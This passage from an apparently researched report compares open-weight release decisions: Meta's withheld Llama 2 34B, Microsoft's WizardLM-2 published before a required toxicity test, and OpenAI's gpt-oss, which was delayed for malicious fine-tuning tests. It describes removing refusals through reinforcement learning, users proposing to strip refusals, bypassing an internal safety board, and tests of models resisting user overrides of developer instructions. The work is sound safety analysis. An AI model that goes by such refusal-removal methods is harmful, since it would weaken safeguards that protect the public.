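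The hardware clue is weaker. Touvron and colleagues list a power limit of 350 watts per chip for the 34B and 400 watts for the other three sizes. They say Meta trained the models on a research cluster with a 400-watt limit and a production cluster with a 350-watt limit, so the 34B was very probably trained on the production cluster. A lower power limit slows a chip without making its calculations worse.

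The slower chips would also explain most of the 34B's long training time, which readers had found odd. The 34B took about 30,500 chip-hours per billion parameters, compared with 24,600 for the 70B and 28,400 for the 13B. Touvron and colleagues say the production cluster reached up to 90% of the research cluster's performance. At that ratio, the 34B would have needed about 27,500 on the research cluster, slightly less than the 13B.

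If the cluster had any effect, it may have been to delay the 34B. Finishing the first stage of training later would have left less time for everything after it, including red teaming. Readers also noticed that the 34B is missing from a graph comparing reward models of different sizes, which would make sense if it was ready later than the others. But Touvron and colleagues don't say when any individual size finished training, and they describe taking the 34B through the last stage of chat training with the same settings as the 70B.

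### Commercial and political motives

A company may also withhold a model to protect its business. That motive is hard to identify here because Meta gave away the better 70B model and had another way to keep its largest competitors from using Llama 2. Interconnects notes that the licence did not allow free commercial use in products with 700 million or more monthly users.

Meta seemed to want its models to be popular with hobbyists, and nothing it published suggests that it withheld the 34B to prevent this. The best case for a commercial motive is that the 34B was a convenient size. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 17 gigabytes and fit on a high-end home graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, while the 70B would need about 35 gigabytes. The 34B might therefore have become the most capable Llama 2 model that many individuals could run.

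A political motive is easier to imagine. Interconnects describes Meta's political position at the time as very tenuous and some of the paper's wording as more political than practical. Withholding one model for safety reasons would have let Meta show restraint while giving up little, since users still had three other sizes. There is no direct evidence for this either, and if Meta had wanted to advertise its caution, it would probably have announced the decision somewhere more prominent than a footnote.

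### Why Meta also withheld the base model

None of these explanations fully accounts for why Meta withheld the 34B base model. The base models that Meta published had no safety training, so a red team had no refusals to test. Meta released the 7B, 13B and 70B base models with a warning that developers should add their own safeguards, and it could have released the 34B the same way.

Meta may have withheld the 34B base model because it was worried about what people would do with it. Without a chat model from Meta, anyone who wanted a 34B chat model would have had to make one, probably with much less safety training than Meta's. Releasing both together would have given users a safer alternative from the start. Meta may also have wanted testers to finish looking for dangerous knowledge, which the base and chat models largely share. That reason is less convincing, because the 70B base model was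 already public and almost certainly contained more knowledge.

Meta may also never have considered the two variants separately. The footnote refers to "the 34B model" as though there were only one, and a company that organises its releases by size might have removed that size from the list. If so, Meta withheld one variant for a reason that applied only to the other. All of these explanations are guesses, as Touvron and colleagues do not discuss the question.

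### Code Llama and the withheld weights

In August 2023, the month after the Llama 2 release, Meta published Code Llama, a family of models for writing code, in 7B, 13B and 34B sizes. Meta made these models by training Llama 2 further on code, so the 34B version almost certainly started from the withheld 34B base model. The sizes support this, since Llama 2 had only one model with 34 billion parameters and the closest Llama 1 model had 33 billion.

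*Code Llama* (2023) compares the new models' safety scores with those of Llama 2, including the withheld 34B. Extra training on code had made Code Llama 34B less truthful than Llama 2 34B but also slightly less toxic. The instruction-tuned Code Llama 34B scored 47.37 on TruthfulQA, far below the 67.20 of the Llama 2 chat model, and 0.00 for toxicity, compared with 0.02. Without instruction training, Code Llama 34B scored 34.64 for truthfulness and 17.62 for toxicity, while the Llama 2 34B base model scored 43.45 and 21.19.

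Meta red-teamed Code Llama with people who had also worked on the Llama 2 chat models. They considered a broad range of risks, including requests for malicious code. One of them thought that a model's ability to keep improving its own code was a risk, but that writing code was not what limited attackers.

Meta gave Code Llama and ChatGPT the prompts that the red team had written to obtain malicious code, then scored the answers with the safety reward model from Llama 2 70B. Code Llama's answers tended to score as safer. However, the choice of judge favoured Meta, because the reward model had been trained on judgements by Meta's annotators, who followed Meta's guidelines. Touvron and colleagues had already acknowledged that their reward models might be biased towards their chat models. When they checked for this by using GPT-4 as a second judge, Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT shrank.

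Meta would hardly have built Code Llama 34B on the Llama 2 34B base model if it had withheld that model in July because it thought the weights seriously defective or too dangerous to publish in any form. Any fault was more likely to be in the chat model. The release of Code Llama 34B also shows that Meta's red team had time for a 34B model within weeks, although it spent that time on Code Llama instead of finishing Llama 2 34B.

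The tests on Code Llama do not show how safe the Llama 2 34B chat model was. The two models were trained differently after the base model, and the large difference in their truthfulness shows how much later training can change a model's behaviour. But keeping the original base model private achieved less once Code Llama 34B was public, because people could fine-tune Code Llama into a general assistant, and further training on code was unlikely to have removed most of the base model's knowledge.

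Meta seems never to have published the general 34B models. *Llama 2-34B*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models, still lists the weights as closed. It ranks the 34B 227th of 248 models on an index of general capability, with a score of 94. One of the Llama 1 models, which Epoch AI lists as open-weight from February 2023, scores 97. Baichuan, a Chinese model whose developer published its weights that September, scores 92. By this measure, models about as capable were available both before and soon after Meta's decision. The 34B's marginal risk was therefore probably small in 2023 and is negligible now, and there is little reason left for anyone to want the model.

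### What Meta did not specify

The footnote uses the word "sufficiently", but Meta did not say how much red teaming would have been sufficient. It might have required a certain γ, a violation percentage no higher than those of the other sizes, or a fixed number of testing hours. These standards could have led to different decisions, since a model might have had enough hours of testing but still produced too many violations. Without knowing the standard, outsiders can't tell how far the 34B was from meeting it, or whether the 70B met it comfortably.

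Meta also did not say who made the decision. In their acknowledgements, Touvron et al. thank two executives, Ahmad Al-Dahle and Manohar Paluri, for leadership and support, and credit colleagues in law, policy, communications and privacy with helping to guide the release. They also name 18 organisers of the internal red team, four of whom also co-wrote the paper. Any of these groups might have asked for the delay. The red team had real influence over at least one release if it made the request, but it may only have supplied the reason if the executives did.

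Meta gave no date for finishing the tests or reconsidering the release, so it never had to explain why the delay continued. It did not publish results from the missing red teaming or announce a decision to abandon the model.

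## WizardLM-2, published before a required test and then removed

Meta withheld Llama 2 34B because its red teaming was unfinished. Nine months later, on 15 April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing published two models from the WizardLM-2 family and only then realised that they had skipped a required test. Microsoft removed the weights within hours.

A user on Hugging Face noticed that the weights had disappeared and asked whether they would return. The team, which posts there as WizardLM, apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which was required for all new models. Toxicity tests measure how often a model produces text such as insults, threats or sexual content. The team said it was completing the test quickly and would then re-release the model.

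### Which variants were online

The team announced three models but published only two, the 8x22B and the 7B. It wrote that the 70B would follow "in the coming days". The 7B's original model card, which gobean (2024) saved on release day, contains the same promise. In *winner winner chicken dinner*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, a user who was already running the 8x22B hoped that Microsoft would come back and add the 70B.

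The 8x22B was the largest of the three, with 141 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token. According to the original model card, reproduced in alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the team built it on Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight base model from the French company Mistral. Mistral had released it only the week before, so unless Microsoft had early access, the team trained, evaluated and published its version within days, and could easily have overlooked a step at that speed.

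The team evaluated the usefulness of all three models on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, and in a comparison in which people chose between models' answers. The 8x22B came out slightly behind a November 2023 version of GPT-4 in the human comparison. The model cards contain no safety results. As with Llama 2 34B, the public could see scores for the 70B but could not download its weights, but here the team gave no safety reason for the delay.

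### The Deployment Safety Board

The rule that the team broke is known mainly from a report by The Information, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). In that report, an employee familiar with the process said that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve any AI model before publication. The board tested whether a model could do harmful things, such as create violent or disturbing content.

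Microsoft (2023) had described a narrower role for the board in a policy update for that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK. Microsoft and OpenAI ran the board jointly, under a process they set up in 2021 for frontier models (the most capable ones). A model that reached an agreed capability threshold had to go through a review before its first release. Staff prepared documents for the board on the model's risks, including adversarial testing results, and GPT-4 was among the models it reviewed. Microsoft separately reviewed the safety of its products that used the models.

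Both accounts may be right. Microsoft could have extended the board's role to all models between October 2023 and April 2024, which would fit the team's explanation that it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process. Alternatively, the employee may have described two separate reviews as one. Or the 8x22B, which the team considered close to GPT-4, may have been capable enough to need the board's approval even under the narrower rule.

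The researchers knew that Microsoft restricted what they could publish. In the 2023 model card for WizardLM-13B V1.2, an earlier model, the WizardLM team wrote that its organisation's policy on releasing code, data and models had clearly changed. The team had worked to get the weights released, but Microsoft's lawyers were still reviewing the training data, and the researchers had no authority to publish it. They had therefore been through an approval process before, although it may not have included a toxicity test.

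### How the team could publish anyway

The WizardLM announcement linked to a collection of weights under Microsoft's name on Hugging Face. Someone with permission to upload to Microsoft's account had evidently put them there, and that permission did not depend on the board's approval. Hugging Face does not require companies to prove they have completed an internal safety review before it accepts their files. Policy required the test, but at the moment of publication, compliance depended entirely on the researchers remembering it.

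A required test reliably protects the public only if nobody can publish without it. Microsoft could, for example, have given the upload permission to a separate release team, or used software that kept a model private until the board had recorded its approval. An employee with access to the weights could still have published them from a personal account, but the WizardLM team described an accident, which a simple lock on the company account would have prevented.

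Microsoft had reportedly bypassed the same board before. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker*, according to which Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there and later confirmed it. Windows Central describes similar reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. If these reports are accurate, people at Microsoft could bypass the board deliberately as well as by oversight. Unlike an open-weight release, the Indian test ran on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could end it at any time.

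### What removal achieved

WizardLM-2 remained available after it was removed. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded the model in the few hours it was online and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. RikudouSage's copy of the 7B model, converted to a format designed for ordinary computers, is dated 15 April, the day of the announcement. The team's Discord channel appeared to link to a list of copies, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024).

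In July 2026, more than two years later, alpindale's copy of the 8x22B was still on Hugging Face, which counted 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The team had released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them. The copies stayed up even though Microsoft might have argued that the researchers had no authority to grant that licence.

Users also began to make new variants. In the discussion thread, some were running versions of the 8x22B quantized to about two or four bits per parameter, and one suggested that the model's refusals could be removed. Microsoft's toxicity test would not have covered these variants, even if the company had finished it that week.

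After the removal, people who wanted the original weights had no official files to compare a copy against. gobean said they trusted only the release-day download to match the original. *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (ethanc8, 2024) listed copies of the team's models but warned that they were unverified. Somebody could have altered a copy, deliberately or by mistake, and users would have had trouble detecting it.

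Microsoft still had reasons to remove the models. It didn't yet know how they would perform, and taking down the official version probably meant fewer people came across them. Removal also stopped the release of the 70B model, whose weights the team had not yet uploaded and does not appear to have published since. A delay of a few days, unrelated to safety, did more to keep that model private than the required test did for the other two.

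### The toxicity test that OctoAI commissioned

The WizardLM-2 team said only that the required test had not been done, which did not show whether the model was toxic. But many people on Reddit presumed that Microsoft had removed it for being toxic, according to OctoAI, a company that hosted AI models for customers.

OctoAI had started offering the 8x22B to customers almost as soon as it came out, and kept it available after Microsoft removed it. That same week, OctoAI published the results of a toxicity test by Vijil, a company that sells evaluations of AI systems. Vijil took prompts from the public benchmark RealToxicityPrompts, an AI model built to generate hostile prompts, and human red-teaming experts. It chose the most provocative prompts in each category and used another AI model to judge whether the answers were toxic.

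Vijil gave 9,900 prompts to WizardLM-2 8x22B, to its base model, and to Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older and smaller chat model from Mistral. The table shows how many prompts each model failed, calculated from the pass rates OctoAI published.

| Test | Prompts | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x22B base | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 1,000 | 35 | 244 | 46 |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 36 | 204 | 36 |
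| Severe toxicity | 1,000 | 26 | 202 | 32 |
| Identity attacks | 1,000 | 0 | 132 | 10 |
| Flirtation | 1,000 | 6 | 70 | 7 |
| Sexually explicit | 1,000 | 7 | 63 | 5 |
| Threat | 1,000 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Continuation | 2,850 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OctoAI reported overall scores of 98.33 for WizardLM-2, 89.46 for the base model and 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The first two are simple averages of each model's percentage pass rates on the nine tests. The third appears to be a mistake, because the same calculation gives 98.49. WizardLM-2 was therefore about level with the older chat model, despite the gap in the published scores. WizardLM-2 failed 112 individual prompts and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct failed 136, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

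The base model, which anyone could already download, is a more informative comparison. It failed 949 prompts, more than eight times as many as WizardLM-2. By this measure, WizardLM-2 added little toxicity risk to what Mistral had released the week before. It may have added other risks, because a model that follows instructions well is easier to use for harmful purposes.

Vijil's test provides little evidence about those other risks. Its categories mostly concern offensive language, so a model that politely explained how to build a bomb might pass. The test closest to red teaming, the adversarial attacks, had only 50 prompts. WizardLM-2 failed two of them and the other models failed none, but with so few prompts its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The largest test, continuation, did not distinguish between the models.

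OctoAI published no results for the 7B model, so any conclusion about that model's toxicity would be an inference. OctoAI also didn't state which prompt format Vijil used, although the WizardLM team had asked users to follow its format strictly to get good answers.

Both companies had a commercial interest in the result. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2 and ended its post by inviting developers to try it, while Vijil gained publicity for its testing service. The error in the overall scores happened to favour the model OctoAI was promoting. But OctoAI published the pass rate for every test, so readers can find the error, and it released more figures than Microsoft did.

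### No results and no re-release

Microsoft does not appear to have published its own toxicity results or re-released WizardLM-2. About ten months after the removal, WizardLM's Hugging Face page still showed the promise to re-release the model, and no later post had fulfilled it. The team was still making public announcements in July 2024, when it announced a paper on generating training data and mentioned WizardLM-2 as a model that had used such data. The WizardLM account listed no public models in June 2026, but this is weaker evidence because a separate account in the team's name hosts at least one of its 2023 models.

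Vijil tested the 8x22B within days, so the work involved in a toxicity test can hardly explain Microsoft's silence. Microsoft's own test may have been stricter, and the model may have failed it. Another review may have found a different problem, or Microsoft may have seen little point in re-releasing a model people could already get elsewhere. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media at the time and has published nothing since that settles the question.

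Microsoft's later documents describe its review process in general terms. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), published the month after the removal, describes mandatory risk assessments before deployment and technical means of rolling applications back. Rollback would not have helped with WizardLM-2. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that pre-deployment review and red teaming covered every release of Phi, Microsoft's family of small models, and that the company had introduced an internal tool for documenting reviews. Such a tool would prevent another accidental release only if it also controlled who could upload a model.

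Microsoft now has a formal policy for its most capable models. It explains in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it may deploy a model it rates as low or medium risk with appropriate safeguards, but that a high or critical rating requires further review and mitigation first. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists risks including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not toxicity. A model like WizardLM-2 could therefore satisfy this policy without the toxicity test the team missed in 2024, unless a separate Microsoft rule still requires it.

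## OpenAI's gpt-oss, delayed for further safety tests

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight release to run more safety tests, whereas Microsoft had discovered only after publishing WizardLM-2 that it had skipped a test. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, it tried to make the larger model dangerous and measured how far the attempt succeeded.

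### Two delays, one of them for safety

OpenAI had planned to release the model by the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 10 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would come later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". He did not mention safety. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* said the delay might be good news. A month later, BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* said Altman had never explained what the team had done.

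OpenAI delayed the release a second time on 11 July, a few days before the new release date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Altman wanted more time for safety testing, especially in "high-risk areas", and did not know how long it would take. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, added, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later. OpenAI released it 25 days after announcing the delay.

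OpenAI did not say in July which tests were missing, and the documents it published in August describe many tests without dating them, so the exact purpose of the delay is unclear. The best clue comes from METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviewed OpenAI's method. The draft METR first saw had results only for o4-mini, a closed model. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the replies. That period would fit inside the delay, so much of the work on gpt-oss itself may have happened then, though neither organisation says so.

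Readers can at least compare OpenAI's explanation for delaying gpt-oss with a large body of results, whereas Meta never published the red teaming for which it had supposedly held back Llama 2 34B.

### How malicious fine-tuning works

The main test was malicious fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own model further to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that other developers had estimated the harm from open-weight releases by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Those refusal rates apply to the model as published, but a determined attacker would modify it first. OpenAI reasoned that if it could not make gpt-oss dangerous enough to cross its risk threshold, even with its best training methods, an outside attacker probably could not either.

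Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They assume this attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

OpenAI first removed the model's refusals through reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. The refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model did about as well as before on a benchmark of difficult science questions. Without this stage, a tester could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. For example, the published gpt-oss model scored zero on one set of biology questions only because it refused to answer them.

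OpenAI then tried to increase the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. It trained a biology version on specialist material and on using a web browser, because browsing had raised scores in its earlier biology tests. It trained a cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must exploit a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden string of text. The model could browse the web during these challenges, so OpenAI blocked sites that contained the solutions. OpenAI has not released either version.

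OpenAI tracks a third category of severe risk, AI self-improvement, but did not fine-tune the model for it. OpenAI judged the model far from dangerous in that category and thought a little more training would not change this.

### What the fine-tuned models could do

OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its threshold. In biology, it also compared them with those of human experts and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with some from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

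| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | About level with all three |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
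| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |
| Average of four tests from SecureBio | Not given | Not compared | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | Not compared | 3 points below | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | None | Not compared | Both scored zero | Not compared |

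Fine-tuning considerably improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It remained weakest at working out why an experiment had gone wrong, even after OpenAI trained it further to find errors in protocols. It also could not read images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity, and the gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error. Removing refusals could not help because the original model had never refused these tasks, and the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws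 might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, while OpenAI's model card ranks o3 first. The rankings probably differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b saved shortly before its training ended, whereas the model card reports results for the release version. A point or so matters little here, but some of the evidence about the 120b model also came from weights slightly different from those released.

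### The decision rule

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model is rated High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had begun treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology that July. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from a model rated High. OpenAI could not enforce filters or account bans on an open-weight model, so a High rating would have been very difficult to reconcile with publishing gpt-oss, although OpenAI did not say outright that it would have stopped the release.

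OpenAI instead describes two questions it investigated. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not achieved this. The second, a question about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. OpenAI answered no, because on most of the tests another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. Marginal risk also figured in the later decisions on Inkling, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

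The second answer depended on what other companies had published. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which strengthened the case for release even though gpt-oss itself had not become safer.

Wallace and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk could eventually add up to the High level, and argue that developers must consider absolute risk as well. Small increases could also have added up during GPT-2's staged release in 2019, when OpenAI set no limit. In 2025, OpenAI had the High level as a limit.

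The public still doesn't know exactly where that limit is. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, and OpenAI replied that it considers test results, threat models and safeguards in a "holistic process." When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning for them.

The choice of expert score could determine whether a developer reported a model as better or worse than experts. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model OpenAI compared beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. METR also noted that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Much of the confidence that o3 and gpt-oss were below High therefore came from ProtocolQA.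 TroubleshootingBench later gave some independent support, because o3 fell short of the experts there as well.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed its draft and details of its training data to METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how well AI agents exploit software flaws. It also held a one-hour question session with them. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

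Some of these changes made the test stricter. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in protocols, where the model was furthest behind experts, which gave it a better chance of reaching High. It also created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, whereas ProtocolQA uses published protocols that a model may have seen in training. Other changes improved the reporting, such as separating refusals from genuine failures.

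OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

- **More elaborate tools in every test.** One proposal was to generate several attempts each time and select the best. OpenAI had tried something similar in some tests and expected little benefit from repeating it everywhere.
- **Dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds.** A reviewer thought it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
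- **Scoring open and closed models together.** An attacker could ask a closed model the questions it will answer and use an open one for the rest. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which are harmless in themselves, so the combined score would reveal little.

The last reply seems weaker than the other two. It explains why OpenAI's existing tests could not measure this kind of attack, but an attacker's real questions might be refused much more often.

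METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI fully implemented eight of the 17, including five of the urgent ones, and only partly addressed the request for clear criteria. These figures leave five recommendations from the other reviewers, but OpenAI's total of 12 urgent recommendations would require six from them, so the two organisations must have counted or labelled some items differently.

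METR's review was also narrow, covering the method but not the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. SecureBio had a broader role because it also tested gpt-oss-120b. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI's research partners on GPT-2 had worked under similar restrictions.

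### From the larger model to the smaller

OpenAI applied malicious fine-tuning to o4-mini in the first trial and then to gpt-oss-120b, but it reports no such test of gpt-oss-20b. Wallace and colleagues say only that they focused on the more capable of the two gpt-oss models. The implied argument is that if a well-equipped attacker can't get the larger model to High, nobody can get the smaller one there.

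OpenAI estimated that the most dangerous capability an attacker could get from gpt-oss-120b is below the High threshold. To conclude the same about gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI also needs to assume that an attacker could get nothing more dangerous from the smaller model than from the larger one.

OpenAI published benchmark results for both sizes, which give a rough check on the second premise. The table shows percentages, and higher is better. The first five rows measure ability and the last four measure safe behaviour.

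| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| Difficult health conversations (HealthBench Hard) | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4 | 60.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025, no tools) | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Safe answers on violent crime | 81.7 | 74.4 |
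| Safe answers on sexual content involving minors | 96.7 | 86.6 |
| Safe answers on personal data | 88.8 | 92.1 |
| Protecting a phrase that the app's developer made secret | 90.9 | 66.1 |

The larger model is far ahead on tests that depend on knowledge. Wallace and colleagues think that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge about the world, so the inference is strongest in biology, the field that worried OpenAI most. In software the two sizes are almost equal, and the smaller one is slightly ahead at the medium reasoning setting, so the ordering is less certain in cybersecurity. But the 120b model could not break into any of the simulated networks unaided, so the 20b would have to be much better than the 120b to come close to High.

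The inference also requires the two models to have had similar training. OpenAI trained both with a process similar to the one it used for o4-mini. If it had given only the 20b extra training in virology, for instance, results from the 120b would have been a poor guide. An attacker could add such training after release, but could do the same to the larger model. The smaller model takes somewhat less computation to train because it uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token, compared with 5.1 billion for the larger one. The same amount of computation would therefore allow very roughly 1.4 times as much training, which is unlikely to make up for the difference in knowledge.

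The inference from the 120b to the 20b was therefore sound for dangerous capabilities, provided OpenAI's estimate for the 120b was right. Meta later used inferred ratings for some of its Muse models too.

Such an inference works only when the larger model stays below High. If gpt-oss-120b had reached High, that would not have shown whether gpt-oss-20b had too. A developer in that position has to test the smaller models separately or treat them as High as a precaution. OpenAI faced this situation in 2026 with a closed family, GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it treated all three models as High in biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient.

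The 20b's refusals, however, can't be reliably inferred from the 120b's. On OpenAI's harder set of forbidden requests, the 20b did worse than the 120b in eight of 11 categories and better in three. It gave unsafe answers to 13.4% of the prompts about sexual content involving minors, compared with 3.3% for the 120b. OpenAI also found the 20b much worse at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, which matters to companies that build products on the model.

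A capability rating also leaves out how many people can use a model. The 120b needs a graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the 20b runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes, such as a Mac laptop (Fortune, 2025). People without an expensive chip can rent one or use a company that hosts the larger model, but those companies may keep records or watch for abuse, whereas nobody monitors a model on a private laptop. The number of private users matters more than capability for abusive or illegal content, but less for biological weapons. The 20b is easier to access than the 120b, and its refusals are mostly weaker.

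### Objections to the method

Malicious fine-tuning can fail to reveal everything a model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that their tools were simple and that attackers might gain more by combining several models. However, OpenAI used its most effective internal training methods, and several attempts to improve the model's performance further had little effect. Taking the model's most common answer over many attempts at biology questions did not improve its scores. In cybersecurity, none of the additional techniques OpenAI tried raised the score by more than four percentage points.

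This defence applies best to attackers in 2025. The weights will remain available while training methods improve and computing becomes cheaper, so a later attacker may achieve more than OpenAI did. OpenAI also limited the kind of attacker it considered. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes its own weights. Someone else could misuse those weights, but OpenAI's threat model does not cover the start-up's work.

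An attacker might also restore knowledge that OpenAI had removed. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the cut mattered, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, after training both to stop refusing. The two models scored about the same on biology, which suggests that an attacker would gain little by quickly restoring the missing data, but also that the cut provided little protection. OpenAI did not try restoring the data, and Wallace and colleagues accept that doing so might make the model more capable.

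Another problem is that OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the competing open-weight models, as it did its own, and in most of the comparisons they had no browser. This makes the comparison unfair, but mostly in a way that overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds, because the other models would probably have scored higher with the same treatment.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI itself had judged o3 to be below High, partly using thresholds that it keeps private. OpenAI also offered o3 only through its own servers, and an open-weight model with the same abilities is more dangerous because it lacks the safeguards on those servers. The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests.

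The tests are also indirect. Most consist of harmless questions about skills an attacker would need, and none measures whether a novice could use the model to do something dangerous. A low score is still useful, because a model that can't find an error in a laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through a difficult one. Gpt-oss also had some high scores, which are harder to interpret.

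The method covers only the risks for which the developer trains. OpenAI's two versions don't show how far someone could adapt gpt-oss for fraud, propaganda or sexual abuse material. The published evidence on those harms is mostly about the model's refusals, which OpenAI had shown it could remove almost completely.

### Whether OpenAI has used the method again

OpenAI published two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on 29 October 2025. It trained the gpt-oss models further to label content according to a written policy, so that a website could use them to find posts that break its rules. OpenAI tested them with ROOST, an organisation that works on open tools for online safety. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) gives results for both sizes on tests that include forbidden requests, jailbreaks and conflicting instructions.

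OpenAI does not seem to have published a new round of malicious fine-tuning for these models. It had a reasonable case for relying on the earlier results, since an attacker could already start from the original gpt-oss, and training a model to label content is unlikely to teach it much biology. But the evidence about the dangerous capabilities of the smaller model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, would then come from gpt-oss-120b, which differs from it in both size and training.

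No later open-weight model from OpenAI appears to have had the full test either. OpenAI does not describe any of the releases it listed between 9 July and 4 November 2026 as open-weight. If it wanted to publish the weights of a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Luna, it would hardly need malicious fine-tuning to answer the first of its two questions, because it already treats Luna as High. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level. They suggested that developers would then need new safeguards, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks, and society would need better defences against biological and cyber threats.

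## Meta's Muse models, some opened and some kept closed

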